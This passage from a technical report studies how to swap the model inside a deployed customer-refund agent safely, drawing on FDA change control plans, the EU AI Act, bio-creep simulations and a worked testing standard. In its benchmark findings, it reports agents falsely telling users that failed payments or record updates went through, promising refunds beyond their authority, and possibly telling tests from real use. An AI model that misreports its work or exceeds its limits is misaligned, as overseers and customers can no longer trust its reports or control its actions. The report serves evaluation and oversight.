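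The shop should count these consistent flips separately from the average and the measure of consistency. For most behaviours, it could accept a small share of consistent flips if the candidate also corrects more of the incumbent's mistakes. For tight-limit behaviours, a single consistent flip should stop the swap until somebody has examined it. For example, better results on other cases don't make up for a candidate always deciding a suspected fraud case alone when the incumbent always handed it to a person.

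Anderson and Hauck's distinction also suggests a separate slice for customers in the middle of a dispute. A new customer has no earlier answer to compare with, but a customer whom the incumbent told last week to send a photograph and expect a refund will notice if the candidate refuses the refund. The shop can avoid some of these cases by letting the incumbent finish the disputes it started, as long as it is still available.

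## Medical AI devices and the EU AI Act: rules for changing a system in use

The slice-wise gate judges one update at a time, but an agent may go through many, and in regulated fields the law may restrict them. The FDA lets makers of medical AI agree on changes with it in advance. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to reassess them after some changes. Neither sets a numerical margin for a model swap.

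### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA normally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change generally requires a new submission, which may be one reason makers rarely retrained their models in the past. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 416 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023 and found that only six reported retraining on new data.

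A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission for future changes when it first submits the device. The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it. It includes acceptance criteria that the maker fixes in advance.
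- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make any change the plan describes without a new submission, if the maker follows the protocol and the changed device passes. If the maker releases a changed device that fails, the FDA generally considers it adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. These details come from the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

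A plan cannot change the device's intended use. It generally should not change the patients and conditions the device is for, although it can sometimes add a specific group within the original population. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The FDA judges each plan for one particular device, whereas the SUPAC levels apply to all ordinary tablets.

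The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. A case study by Wu and colleagues shows why the comparison with the original matters. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital, then retrained them on X-rays from another. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Retraining raised the AUC at the new hospital by an average of 0.075 but lowered it at the original one by 0.176, a decline that a maker testing only at the new hospital would have missed.

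HeartFocus, DESKi's software for heart ultrasound, is one device with an authorised plan. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* counts 12 authorisations in that quarter that referred to a plan. Eleven used the ordinary route for devices similar to one already on the market, which took a median of 170.5 days. HeartFocus used a shorter route, with a median of 29 days, but the FDA had already cleared its plan through the ordinary route. DESKi still had to return to the FDA, so having a plan does not rule out later submissions.

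### Whether a plan could cover a new language model

The 2024 guidance doesn't rule out replacing a general-purpose language model, but it requires planned changes to be specific, which makes this difficult. A plan to "use the newest model available" would probably be too vague, while moving to the same vendor's next version, with a fixed test set and a limit for each kind of error, seems more plausible. Under the guidance, makers should also explain their retraining data and any changes to the model's architecture, which a company that rents its model usually can't do.

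A device's design can also affect what its maker needs to test when replacing the model. The FDA cleared UpDoc's diabetes software on 23 December 2025. According to McGuireWoods, UpDoc describes it as the first medical software to use patient-facing language models. The software collects data from the patient through conversation and carries out a treatment plan that a healthcare provider has specified. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes this design as a conversation on the outside and a fixed protocol on the inside. A new model could still misunderstand a patient's blood sugar reading and enter the wrong number into the protocol, but it could not invent a new dosing rule. A maker could therefore concentrate its tests on whether the new model records the patient's answers correctly.

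The FDA asked for public comments on the problem in August 2026. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering several ways to handle changes, including those that a model's developer makes. These range from having the device maker only document the change in its own records to requiring the FDA's authorisation first. Change control plans are one option in between.

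Several ideas in the paper resemble the limits proposed for the refund agent. According to Innolitics, a maker might retest a modified device on the same capabilities it tested before launch. For devices that advise patients when to seek care, the FDA would count both too many and too few referrals as failures, which requires a two-sided limit. Excessive refusals would also count against a device. An agent would have to stop for human approval before taking irreversible actions.

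The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells related services, proposed this trade to the FDA in 2024 and argues that it would give the FDA more evidence at a lower cost to makers. That may be true for common errors that a nightly test can measure, but the trade is riskier for rare or irreversible harms. Reports from the market can also leave a question open for years, as they did with Budeprion until a direct test of 24 people settled it.

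### How small losses add up

A maker with an authorised plan can update its device repeatedly, and each update may be slightly worse than the last. Researchers first described this problem, known as bio-creep, in drug trials. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the one before it, the drugs can gradually become less effective.

Suppose the refund shop replaces its model ten times. Each candidate decides correctly 2 percentage points less often than the model it replaces, which is within the 3-point margin.

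| Swap | Decisions right | Loss from the previous model | Loss from the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 86% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 80% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 70% | 2 points | 20 points |

The first model was right 90% of the time, so it made 1,000 wrong decisions on the shop's 10,000 requests a month. After a series of swaps that each met the shop's own standard, the number of wrong decisions is 3,000 a month.

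Adding test cases does not prevent this. If each pair of models disagrees on 12% of requests, a test with 820 cases passes a candidate that is 2 points worse only about one time in five. With 7,400 cases, it passes the same candidate 80% of the time, because the larger sample is enough to show that the loss is within the margin. The shop has to compare candidates with a different model. If it requires every candidate to be within 3 points of the first model, the second swap in the table already exceeds the limit.

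Alternatively, the shop could keep comparing each new model with the one it replaces and divide the 3 points among ten swaps. Each swap would then have a margin of 0.3 points, and testing it would take about 82,000 cases, more than eight months of requests.

### Simulations of approval policies

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update had to be within 5 points of the reference version on both measures and better on at least one.

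In one simulation, the manufacturer repeatedly proposed models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed models first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version, averaged over 50 repetitions.

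| Approval policy | Slow decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each model only with the last version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. It worked in the second because an extra requirement blocked any model that had become worse on both measures. The replacements in the refund agent example would also fail this requirement, unless each new model was better at something else. In practice, new models usually are, even if they are only cheaper or faster.

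Comparing only with the first version prevented the slow decline, but once the software had improved from about 70% to 80%, the first version was too low a standard, and the policy approved a series of worse models. The only policy that did well in both simulations required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

The FDA's two comparisons, with the previous version and with the original, may miss a gradual decline that follows an improvement. Suppose the refund agent starts at 90%, improves to 96%, and then loses 2 points in each of four swaps. It ends at 88%, though no version is more than 3 points below its predecessor or the original. A third comparison, with the best version so far, would stop the decline at the second of these swaps. A device maker could catch such a decline by raising its acceptance criteria after each proven improvement.

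Whichever reference is chosen, a long series of updates gives bad candidates many chances to pass by luck. Feng and colleagues therefore gave their policy an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, which returns after a set number of updates. In any such period, the expected number of bad approvals stays at or below 0.2.

The budget slows down good updates. When every proposed model was 4 points better than the approved one, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 75% with the budget, 77% when comparing with the last version, and 79% when approving everything immediately. The policy also assumes the patients stay similar. When the simulation kept changing which model was better, the policy averaged 69%, slightly below the 71% from never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approvals with a thorough expert review every couple of years.

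### When the first model is gone

The shop may be unable to compare a candidate with its first model because the provider has shut that model down. One solution is to save the first model's decisions on a fixed set of requests. But if a team uses the same requests for every swap, it will gradually choose prompts and models that suit those requests.

The shop could instead add up the differences it measured at each swap, but the uncertainty would also accumulate. After ten swaps, each tested on 820 new cases, the 90% interval for the total change extends about 6 points on either side, which is too wide for a 3-point margin.

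The most practical reference may be an absolute floor, such as requiring every candidate to get more than 87% of fresh, hand-marked decisions right. With about 720 cases, a candidate whose true score is 90% has an 80% chance of passing, and the test doesn't require running the old model. However, a floor works only if the requests stay about equally difficult. If they become easier, a worse model can pass, so the shop should also compare each candidate with its immediate predecessor on the same cases.

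### A lifetime limit for an agent that judges bioequivalence

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, applied an error budget to an agent that analyses bioequivalence studies. The agent decides whether a test product is equivalent to the original, or refers the study to a person. It may wrongly claim equivalence at most 5% of the time, as in the FDA's rule for generics.

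In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update to the agent, such as a new setting or decision rule. Before an update took effect, a validator did the following:

1. It froze the new version.
2. It simulated new studies of products whose true ratio was at or beyond the 80% or 125% limit, with different numbers of volunteers, dropout rates and levels of variation.
3. It calculated an upper confidence bound on how often the new version wrongly claimed equivalence.
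4. It accepted the update only if this bound was at most 4.52% in every scenario.

The error rate limit is 4.52%, slightly below 5%, to leave room for a validation error. Over the agent's lifetime, the chance of accepting any version whose true error rate exceeds this limit in the tested scenarios is at most 0.5%. This bound covers only the acceptance of faulty versions, so a valid version can still misjudge a study.

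To keep this promise for an unlimited number of updates, the validator makes each test stricter than the last. Update number r may use the following share of the lifetime risk:

δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²)

Here δ is the lifetime risk of 0.5%, and δ₀ is the 0.1% of it reserved for errors in the reference analysis. The sum of 1/r² over all positive whole numbers r is π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than δ − δ₀. The first update may use 0.24%, and the tenth 0.0024%.

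Sun and colleagues ran each approval method 20 times:

| Method | Runs that ever used a version with an error rate above 5% | Chance of recognising equivalent products, compared with the best valid choices |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 100% | Not comparable, because the versions were invalid |
| Accept updates that recognise more equivalent products | 100% | Not comparable, because the versions were invalid |
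| Reuse one fixed set of simulated studies | 20% | Not comparable in the invalid runs |
| Allow only options listed in advance | 0% | 52% |
| Lifetime limit with new simulations | 0% | 82% |

Without validation, the error rate reached 9.8%. The second method failed because a version can recognise more equivalent products by labelling more products as equivalent, whether or not they are. A company could make the same mistake by accepting a new refund model because it pays more of the refunds customers deserve, if it also pays more refunds they don't deserve. The third result is direct evidence that reusing a test set can let bad updates through.

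The shop could use the same formula for its own swaps. With a lifetime risk of 5%, a 3-point margin and 12% disagreement, the first swap would need about 980 cases and the tenth about 2,400, compared with 820 for a single test at 5%. Those numbers are feasible, but the guarantee would hold only if the reference stayed fixed and the shop used fresh cases for each swap.

The study also shows how the design of the rest of the agent can make it safer to replace the model. Suppose the agent can choose only from a fixed list of analyses, and ordinary code calculates each result. The validator can test a worst-case rule that claims equivalence whenever at least one analysis on the list supports it. If that rule makes few enough false claims of equivalence, the agent will too, whichever model chooses the analysis. The company can then replace the model without new simulations, as long as the list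 stays the same.

Sun and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis-testing agent that lacked this protection. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the agent's estimated error rate from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%. Both models are old, but the size of the increase shows how much the protection can matter.

A worst-case guarantee is less useful for the refund agent. Its permissions limit it to paying $200 per request, but at 10,000 requests a month that still allows $2 million in payments. Such a guarantee is more useful for narrower behaviours that the payment system can restrict, such as who receives the money.

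Another advantage of simulated studies over the shop is that the researchers know the right answer without asking anyone. The simulated studies' guarantee also covers only the scenarios they simulate. In 24 of 690 other scenarios, the error rate was above 5%, reaching at most 5.8%. The method assumes that the agent can't distinguish simulated studies from real ones, and Claude Mythos 5.2 shows that this assumption may fail for agents built on recent models.

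### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, judge people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in many medical devices. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that sorts job applications would be.

Before selling such a system, its maker must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the maker did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

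A new model in the hiring agent doesn't change the agent's purpose, but it may affect compliance with the Act's requirements, which cover accuracy, robustness, security, record-keeping and human oversight. If accuracy falls below the level the maker declared in its instructions, the swap fairly clearly affects compliance. If accuracy stays the same but the agent rejects different applicants, the effect on compliance is less clear, because the Act doesn't specify a margin for such differences. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions a new operating system or software architecture as a change that may affect compliance. Replacing the model seems at least as fundamental, so a cautious maker should treat an unplanned swap as a substantial modification unless it has good evidence that compliance is unaffected.

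Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the maker carries out this assessment itself. It checks its quality management, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. For medical devices, the EU's device rules often require an outside body to be involved.

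The same article contains an exemption similar to the one the FDA's plans provide. If a system continues to learn after release, changes the maker determined in advance and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. A model swap is not learning in this sense, but the definition in Article 3(23) also excludes changes the maker foresaw or planned, so a maker could reasonably argue that a well-described swap is exempt too. That argument would be more credible if the maker documented the tests and margins in advance, as it would in an FDA plan. For a hiring agent, though, no regulator would normally review those tests and margins beforehand.

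The 2024 text of the Act applies the high-risk rules to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A maker should check Article 113 in the latest consolidated version of the Act before relying on either set of dates. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already in use before the rules start to apply fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing the model could be such a change, and so bring an old system under the rules for the first time.

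### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the maker of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan. Waiting for complaints, as the FDA largely did with Budeprion, would not be enough. Companies that use the system must also monitor it and tell the maker about risks. Article 73 requires the maker to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner for the most serious ones.

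The Act doesn't specify how many cases to check or how large a decline should trigger action. The maker could base both numbers on the margins it used before release. It should also monitor the system even when the model hasn't changed. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for breast cancer screening whose recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, tripled after a software update to the X-ray machines, although the AI itself was the same. Similarly, an update to the shop's order database could change what the refund agent reads and how it decides.

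### When the model's provider makes the change

The definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on who made the change. If the maker of a hiring agent rents a model and the model's provider replaces it, the agent has changed, and the maker remains responsible for compliance. Google would have changed any high-risk agent built on gemini-3.5-flash in this way when it redirected requests for that model.

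Article 25 of the Act requires the maker to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the maker needs. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation for such makers up to date, with an exception for some open-source models. But neither article gives the maker a right to keep the old model or a fixed period in which to test the new one. The maker has to negotiate these terms, and a small company may have little bargaining power.

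If a company that uses a high-risk agent replaces its model, and this is a substantial modification, Article 25 treats the company as the maker of the changed system, with the maker's duties. A company that swaps the model to save money could therefore become responsible for a new conformity assessment.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA similarly holds the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished device, whoever made the underlying model. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to updates from the model's provider, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could give it confidential information for device makers to refer to. According to Innolitics, this could include commitments to announce updates. Submission would be voluntary,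 however, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose information.

Until the rules are clearer, the maker of an agent should fix the model version, test the agent regularly, and have a contract that requires the provider to give notice of changes to the model. If the provider changes the model anyway, a hiring agent could keep sorting applications while a person decides every rejection, until the new model has passed the full tests.

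## A worked standard for a customer-refund agent

Neither the FDA nor the EU AI Act gives the refund shop a margin for a model swap, so the shop has to write its own standard. Several works from 2026 offer parts it could use, including ways to sort tests by risk, rules for inconclusive results and plans for a gradual release.

### Two published proposals

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies write "production contracts", measurable rules for how a model must behave. The company sorts its tests into risk categories, runs each test several times and scores every category separately. A gate compares the scores with the contract, and any violation triggers a review before the company adopts the new model. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every structured output correctly and produce no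 security violations.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Code for logins and database queries stayed fairly stable between models, while structured outputs changed more. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but it could also be chance, because identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another.

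Scoring each risk separately is worth copying. The thresholds are less convincing, and Chishti and colleagues call the ones in their trial "intuitive". No test can establish a violation rate of zero. With 25 prompts and five runs of each, a model can have at most 125 clean runs, and even that result is compatible with a true violation rate of 2.4%. A fixed threshold of 95% also allows a drop from 99% to 96%, which quadruples the errors.

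*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) accounts for the uncertainty with three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Anything else is inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs the interval starts at 79%, and after 100 runs at 83%, so both results are inconclusive. The agent passes only after about 200 runs. A sequential version checks the evidence after every run and stops once the result is clear, which roughly halves the number of runs for an agent that is working well.

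AgentAssay uses a different rule to compare a new version with an old one, passing the new version if the test finds no significant decline and was large enough to detect one the size of the margin. This is the power approach, which the FDA abandoned for generic drugs, and it can pass a version without ruling out a loss larger than the margin. With a 3-point margin and an 80% chance of detection, a measured loss of 1.9 points would pass even though the 90% interval extends to a loss of 3.9. The shop should keep the three verdicts but base them on non-inferiority and equivalence tests.

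Red Hat, a software company, published example thresholds for AI agents in July 2026. Its tests send each query eight times. One example requires the agent to pick the right tool in 85% of the runs, which means at least seven of the eight. An agent that picks the right tool only 80% of the time would pass about half of these tests. The example threshold for a customer-support agent is 90%, which means all eight runs, and an agent with the same 80% accuracy would pass about one test in six. That may be good enough for a nightly check, but it is too weak a basis for approving a model swap.

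### How much evidence each change needs

The standard below is an illustration. Nobody has published or adopted it, and the shop's figures are invented. The first step is to classify the change using the levels proposed earlier.

| Change | Tight-limit behaviours | Other behaviours | Trial with real customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: same weights on different servers | 300 requests above the $200 limit and 100 failed payments, with no violations | Compare tool calls on 200 past requests | None if the checks are clean |
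| Level 2: compressed build | All tests | Task completion and handovers | One week |
| Level 3: new version from the same vendor | All tests | All tests | Three weeks |
| Level 3: model from a new vendor | All tests, repeated after any change to the prompt | All tests, plus output format and several simulated weeks with notes the model wrote itself | Three weeks, starting with a smaller share |

The level 1 check can only find large problems, since 300 clean episodes are compatible with a violation rate of 1%. If it finds anything unusual, the shop should run the full tests. The shop should repeat the check every week, because a provider may move a model to new servers without telling its customers.

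### Behaviours, margins and sample sizes

The table gives two sizes for each test. A good candidate is more likely to pass at the larger size. A pair is one request that both models handle from the same starting point.

| Behaviour | What the shop measures | Margin | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Right outcome, with every required step | At most 3 points worse | 1,030 pairs | 1,800 pairs |
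| Refunds above authority | Pays or promises more than $200 without approval | Below 1 in 1,000 requests above the limit | 3,000 episodes, no failures | 6,300 episodes, at most 2 failures |
| Handover rate | Share of all requests passed to staff | Within 2 points in either direction | 1,710 pairs | 2,600 pairs |
| Missed handovers | Cases that need a person but don't reach one | At most 2 points worse | 930 pairs | 1,620 pairs |
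| Truthful reports | Tells someone that a failed payment went through | Below 1 in 100 failed payments | 300 episodes, no failures | 630 episodes, at most 2 failures |
| Tone | Staff rating from 1 to 5 | Within half a point in either direction | 35 pairs | 50 pairs |

A full standard would also cover private data, payments to the wrong person and instructions hidden in documents.

For the four comparisons with the incumbent, the number of pairs is approximately

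n = (1.645 + b)² × v / margin²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The value of b depends on how likely an equally good candidate should be to pass. For an 80% chance, b is 0.842 in a one-sided test and 1.282 in a two-sided test, where the candidate can fail at either end. For a 95% chance, the values are 1.645 and 1.960. The variance of the difference between paired results is v. If both models succeed equally often, v is simply the share of pairs in which one succeeds and the other doesn't. The smaller tests therefore need:

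- Task completion, if 15% of pairs differ: (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 1,030
- Handover rate, if 8% differ: (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.08 / 0.02² ≈ 1,710
- Missed handovers, if 6% differ: (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 930
- Tone, if the difference in ratings has a standard deviation of 1: (1.645 + 1.282)² × 1 / 0.5² ≈ 35

Task completion has a higher share of differing pairs than the 12% in the earlier examples because it covers more than the refund decision. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields, seven models reached the right outcome in 69% of 840 runs, but in only 14% did they also follow the required process, such as getting authorisation before acting. If the shop checked only whether the right customer got the right refund, it could fail to notice that a candidate skips identity checks.

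By the rule of three, the ceiling on refunds above authority requires 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 clean episodes, and the ceiling on false reports requires 3 / 0.01 = 300. All 3,000 should be requests for more than $200, since an ordinary request gives the agent no reason to exceed its authority. If the shop gets 300 such requests a month, a violation rate at the 0.001 ceiling means about one violation every three months.

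The payment system can block a single payment of $350, but the agent might split it in two or promise the customer the money. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested similar situations in simulated companies. They ran 19 models on 41 tasks, three times each, and blocked every change the agents attempted. In one task, a customer demanded a refund far above the small credit the agent could offer. Some wrong replies promised the money, while others said the finance department was reviewing the request when nobody had sent it there.

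Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same overall violation rate, 22%, so a company that compared only the overall rates could have thought them interchangeable. But on the six refund and order tasks, Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18 runs and Astra in none. On tasks with confidential fields or misleading documents, Astra committed violations in 12 of 36 runs and Opus 5.5 in 3 of 36. Astra's 18 clean runs on the refund and order tasks are still far from enough to meet the shop's standard, because they are compatible with a violation rate of about 15%.

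False reports were the most common violation in the study. All 19 models made them, in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. In 10 of 57 runs of one task, models told a clinic that they had updated a patient's record, even though the system had rejected the update with a message saying that nothing had changed. The shop can test for this by making its simulated payment system reject payments. A candidate that made false reports that often would have almost no chance of passing.

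Sadon and colleagues also included "safe twins", tasks that look like the risky ones but in which the requested action is proper. The shop should likewise include large refunds that a manager has approved, because a candidate can stay under a ceiling on violations by doing very little. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the lowest violation rates, 23%, but did its task correctly in only 25% of runs.

Missed handovers are the hardest cases to collect. The shop can't take them only from requests that the incumbent handed over, because the incumbent would then have a perfect score. In the earlier example, the incumbent missed 25 cases among the 9,000 requests it kept, so staff would have to read about 360 requests to find one. Writing cases based on the shop's fraud and complaint rules is more practical, though written cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

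Tone can have a wide margin because a slightly colder reply rarely harms customers. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous retail policies, also rates tone from 1 to 5, but it separately rates whether an agent is as lenient, strict or ready to escalate as its assigned persona. The shop should score the two separately as well, so that a high rating for tone can't hide a tendency to pay every claim.

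The smaller tests would reject most good candidates. Suppose a candidate matches the incumbent on all four comparisons, and its rates for the two rare failures are a tenth of the ceilings. It has an 80% chance of passing each comparison and a 74% chance of passing each ceiling test. If the results are independent, it passes everything only 22% of the time. With the larger tests, the chance rises to 77%. The shop must choose the size in advance and can't switch to the larger tests after a candidate fails the smaller ones.

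Before relying on the tests, the shop should run them on a version of the agent that it has deliberately damaged. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), removing key safety rules from a support-ticket system lowered its policy score by more than 90 percentage points, and the gate caught the change every time. Such an obvious fault is easy to catch, so the shop should also try a subtle one, such as an instruction that raises the refund limit from $200 to $220.

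### From replay to full use

In the first stage, both models replay past requests on copies of the shop's systems. The shop also tests them on the written cases, the requests above the limit and the failed payments. Most candidates that fail should do so at this stage, where no customer can be harmed.

The candidate then runs silently beside the incumbent for a week, or about 2,300 live requests. It reads each request and proposes actions, but only the incumbent can pay or reply. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which used robots and other embodied agents as its case study, silent running found 40% of the detected regressions after isolated tests had missed them. Some, such as unstable retries, appeared only under live timing. The percentage may be quite different for refunds, but the shop's order database can also respond slowly or return errors that its copy doesn't. Silent running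 works less well in long conversations, because the customer's second message answers the incumbent's reply, not the candidate's.

Next, the candidate handles 10% of real customers for three weeks. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) also suggests a share of about 10%, because a change can do well on a curated test set and still fail on unusual real inputs. The shop should assign customers at random and keep each one on the same model, so that a dispute doesn't pass between the two. Both models should run over the same weeks because, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out, the mix of inputs can shift during a trial. If the shop compared December's refunds with November's, it could mistake the effect of the Christmas rush for a change in the model.

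*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing changes to 5–10% of traffic and watching for 24–48 hours. That may suit a large service, but the refund shop would see only 17 to 67 episodes in that time. Even if all 67 were clean, a harmful action could still occur in up to 4.5% of episodes. Three weeks at 10% would give about 700 episodes and, if all were clean, lower this bound to 0.4%. The shop should therefore run a trial for a set number of episodes rather than a fixed number of hours.

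*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria before a limited release. The shop could stop the trial after one confirmed refund above the agent's authority, one payment to the wrong person or one leak of private data. If the trial ends without meeting any of these criteria, the candidate moves to full use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes similar stages for AI controllers, advises full use only after the operator has tested the monitoring and the rollback. The shop can do this by switching the trial customers back to the incumbent for a day.

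### Monitoring and the way back

The harness should record every tool call and its result, the versions of the model, prompt and harness, the company hosting the model, and every message to a customer. Sadon and colleagues advise companies to keep such logs outside the model and to check the actual system whenever an agent reports a change. For the shop, a program can check each "your refund is on its way" message against the payment records. The logs contain personal data, so the shop also needs to limit access to them and set a deletion date.

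These triggers are based on three assumptions: the incumbent was right 90% of the time, it handed over 10% of requests, and 200 payments fail each month.

| What the shop monitors | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above authority and payments to the wrong person | One confirmed case | Stop the agent's payments at once |
| False reports of failed payments | 6 in a month | Switch back |
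| 250 decisions a week, checked by staff | 37 wrong | Check another 250, and switch back if the result is similar |
| Weekly handover rate | Below 8% or above 12% | Have staff read a sample of the cases |

If the true rate of false reports were at the 1% ceiling, the shop would expect two a month and would see six or more in fewer than 2% of months. If the true rate were 5%, the trigger would go off in more than 90% of months. The weekly sample would cause a false alarm about once every two years. If accuracy fell to 85%, the shop would have a 57% chance of detecting it from the sample in any one week and 92% within three weeks. A program can catch unauthorised payments by comparing them with approvals, but promises are harder to detect because they can be worded in any way.

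Switching back is simple while the old model is available. The shop restores it with the prompt and settings it was tested with, and staff take over disputes that the new model has started handling. Staff should also check the new model's notes before the old model relies on them.

Once the provider has shut the incumbent down, the shop needs another fallback. The best option is a second model, preferably from a different provider, that has already passed the same standard. The shop has to retest it whenever it changes the agent's tools or rules. Without a second model, the shop can lower the agent's limit from $200 to $20, or have the agent prepare refunds for a person to approve. If staff need five minutes for each request, handling all 10,000 requests a month would take about 830 hours, the work of about five full-time employees.

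### Objections to the standard

The margins are judgements, as was the 20% margin for generic drugs, but writing them down before the test lets others challenge them. If an average wrong decision costs the shop $40, for example, a loss of 3 points on 10,000 requests a month would cost $12,000, and the owner can decide whether the new model is worth that. A margin of 2 points would reduce the possible loss to $8,000 but raise the smaller test from 1,030 pairs to about 2,320. Writing the margin down helps less when the harm falls on someone else, because a customer who wrongly loses a refund has no say in the margin, and nobody outside the shop reviews it as the FDA's medical experts would.

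The tests are also expensive. The larger versions require about 15,400 episodes across both models. Bhardwaj puts a complex agent run on a leading model at $5–15, which would make the total $77,000–230,000. But Bhardwaj's own 7,605 test runs cost only $227, or about 3 cents each, and at that price the shop would pay about $460. Refund episodes are short, so the cost is probably much closer to $460. Staff time may cost more. If writing and checking a handover case takes ten minutes, 1,620 cases take 270 hours.

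Cheaper methods exist, but they don't yet replace these tests. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates an agent's full benchmark score from part of a run and the results of earlier runs. It doesn't measure whether the method detects regressions or leads to the right release decision. AgentAssay saves money on some tests by analysing recorded runs, but a new candidate has no recorded runs until someone pays to run it. A small shop could reasonably restrict the agent to refunds under $20 and test less, because each mistake would then cost less.

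Delay can also do harm if the candidate is safer than the incumbent. In the earlier example of a readable administrator's password, keeping Mythos 5 through six weeks of testing would lead to about five more incidents than moving to Mythos 5.2 at once. The shop can avoid most of this harm by immediately removing the password or reducing the incumbent's permissions. It can also run the tests for tight-limit behaviours first and, if the candidate passes, release it early with a lower refund limit. These steps don't fully answer the objection, because restricting permissions can't prevent some failures, such as false reports, and nobody knows before the tests whether the candidate is safer.

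The incumbent's retirement date may force the shop to switch models even if the candidate hasn't passed. With 60 days' notice, the shop can spend two weeks on replay, one week on silent running and three weeks using the candidate with some customers, which leaves 18 days in which it can still return to the incumbent. This schedule is feasible only if the test cases are ready when the notice arrives. If the candidate fails, the shop should fall back on its second model or on staff approval. A shop with neither will probably use the failed candidate anyway. The standard can't prevent that, but the test results would show which of the candidate's permissions to remove first.

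The last objection is that a better model shouldn't have to behave like the old one. Most of the standard doesn't require this, since it sets no limit on how much a candidate can raise task completion or reduce missed handovers and the two rare failures. Only the handover rate and tone have limits in both directions. If the incumbent hands over too many easy cases, the shop can set a lower target before testing and judge the candidate against that.

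Agreeing on what counts as better is often harder. In a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A shop that looked only at savings on refunds would have preferred Opus 5.

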